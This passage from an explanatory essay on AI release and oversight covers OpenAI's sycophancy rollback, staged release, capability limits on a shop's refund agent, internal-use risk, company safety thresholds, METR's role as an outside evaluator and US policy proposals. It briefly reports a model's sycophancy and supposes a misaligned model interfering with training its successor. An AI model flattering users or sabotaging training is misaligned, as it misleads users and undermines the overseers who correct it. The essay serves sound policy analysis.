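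The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own data that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Recovery was quick because OpenAI had a working version to return to, but it couldn't undo anything people had already done on the faulty version's advice. Having that working version is also a reason to think OpenAI should have waited, since users would have lost little by keeping it for another week or two.

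OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the numbers looked good. It also planned to have volunteers try some releases early and give direct feedback, and promised to announce even small updates.

The shop could adopt the rule about impressions with little effort. If a reviewer says that the agent seems too eager to please, the developer can hold the release for a day and read 100 transcripts, looking for examples. It would then have either a specific failure to count or some reason to worry less.

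### When a developer should have to show that a system is safe

No developer of a language model could literally prove it safe before the public uses it, and a ban on everything unproven would also keep out systems that are safer than what they replace. Waymo, for example, could build its safety record only by putting its cars on the road. Some people think developers should have to prove safety first, which seems fair because developers collect the profit while strangers bear much of the harm. They can argue that "proof" need only mean evidence in proportion to the harm. A shop using a system to handle refunds could meet that standard within days. If no developer can meet it for a failure that would kill thousands of people, they would see that as a reason to withhold the system.

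Releasing in stages and learning from use is closer to what companies do. OpenAI defends this approach by arguing that tests won't catch everything and that real use reveals problems it couldn't have predicted. The best objection is that it makes customers into test subjects, usually without asking them, and that some harms are unacceptable even once. Supporters can answer that working without the AI system also leads to failures. If a shop is considering an AI agent to handle refunds, for example, its human staff already send some refunds to the wrong people, and a small release that the shop can reverse may do less harm than another year without the agent. This answer is convincing for refunds, but much less so for harms that could never have happened without the AI system.

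A developer can avoid much of this argument by limiting what the system can do. With the gate in place, the shop knows the most it can lose in a day, even if it does not know how often the agent misreads a message. But limits make a system less useful, so developers face constant pressure to relax them. A shop that starts with refunds of £50 may soon want £500, and each increase will look small. Those who favour limits can respond that the developer should treat every increase as a new release with its own evidence, and that a system with few powers is the safest way to gather that evidence. A simple rule cannot control what the agent says to a customer whose record it needs to open, so the developer still needs tests and review for that.

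All three views treat release as the moment that matters, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before selling it. A misaligned model could, for example, interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

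A rule that applied only at release would not cover Anthropic's Model 2, for example, which the company has no plans to release. Yet SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use the model heavily, including to write software and generate training data.

Testing a model during training helps assess the risk at that time, when the company's own staff and systems are exposed to it. But the model keeps changing, so a clean result in March may be weak evidence about the version the company finishes in June, and the finished model still needs its own tests. Evaluators who spend their time on early versions have less for the final one. Apollo Research also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour, and outsiders can learn more about those by watching over months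 than by testing a model for a few days.

These positions conflict less for the shop than for the most capable models. The shop could release the agent to 5% of customers for 30 days with the gate, the keys and the £50 limit in place, and require staff to approve every change of address. At the tolerated rate, it should expect about three serious failures in that time. It could then decide separately whether to trust the agent with address changes, since a good record on refunds is little evidence that the agent can handle those safely.

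### Company frameworks and outside evaluators

The rules in force in December 2026 mainly concern the companies that build the most capable models, and most are promises made by those companies. A company's safety framework typically names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and states which precautions the company will take if a model reaches it. The company must therefore measure the model's abilities and argue that the precautions are adequate. OpenAI, for example, checks whether its most advanced models could cause severe harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

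Thresholds can be hard to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI began to speed it up. In August, Anthropic judged that this had not happened, though with reduced confidence. METR examined the same question using private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July.

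Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's August report includes new definitions for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. thezvi expects any leading company whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold. If he is right, the frameworks describe a company's intentions fairly well but don't bind it. Relaxing a rule is sometimes justified, since a company that could never do so would write only weak rules, but a change made while a release is waiting deserves suspicion.

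Outside evaluators can check whether a company's account is accurate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give them the employee-like access that METR now has, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to examine internal evidence that it can't publish, and then to publish their conclusions. Evaluators therefore ask for information about training, incidents and whether the company keeps its commitments, as well as test results.

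Working with outsiders has already had an indirect benefit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company came across the transcripts containing the fourth break-in while gathering material for METR. It might never have looked at them without an outside request.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small for the job and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, so the comparison with banking fails on the most important point. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

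METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which a captive evaluator would have been unlikely to do. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how much control the company keeps over what is published. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers progress faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers know that the evidence exists and that much of it was open to several interpretations, but they can't judge it for themselves.

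### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The US government has asked other companies to accept outside checks as well. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they know the standards. The accord is voluntary, and it calls for evidence that a company's controls work, not that a particular model is safe to release.

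Congress has not passed a law that requires approval before release. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in what a developer would have to show, and when:

| Proposal | Main requirement |
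|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm that models unintentionally do to others |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring proof before release, and it would raise the same difficulty. A regulator approving a model must decide how much evidence is enough. If it asks for too little, approval becomes a formality, and if it asks for a failure rate that no test can establish, it will approve nothing. The SAFE AI Act would let officials see evidence from a model's development, which partly answers Apollo Research's concern about internal use. It would also prevent companies from withdrawing access, as they can now, though most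 of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

Liability makes the developer pay for a failure after it happens. If the shop had to pay £2 million for every death that followed a disclosure, it would have a strong reason to include those deaths in its calculations. But liability can only deter a company that can pay, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.
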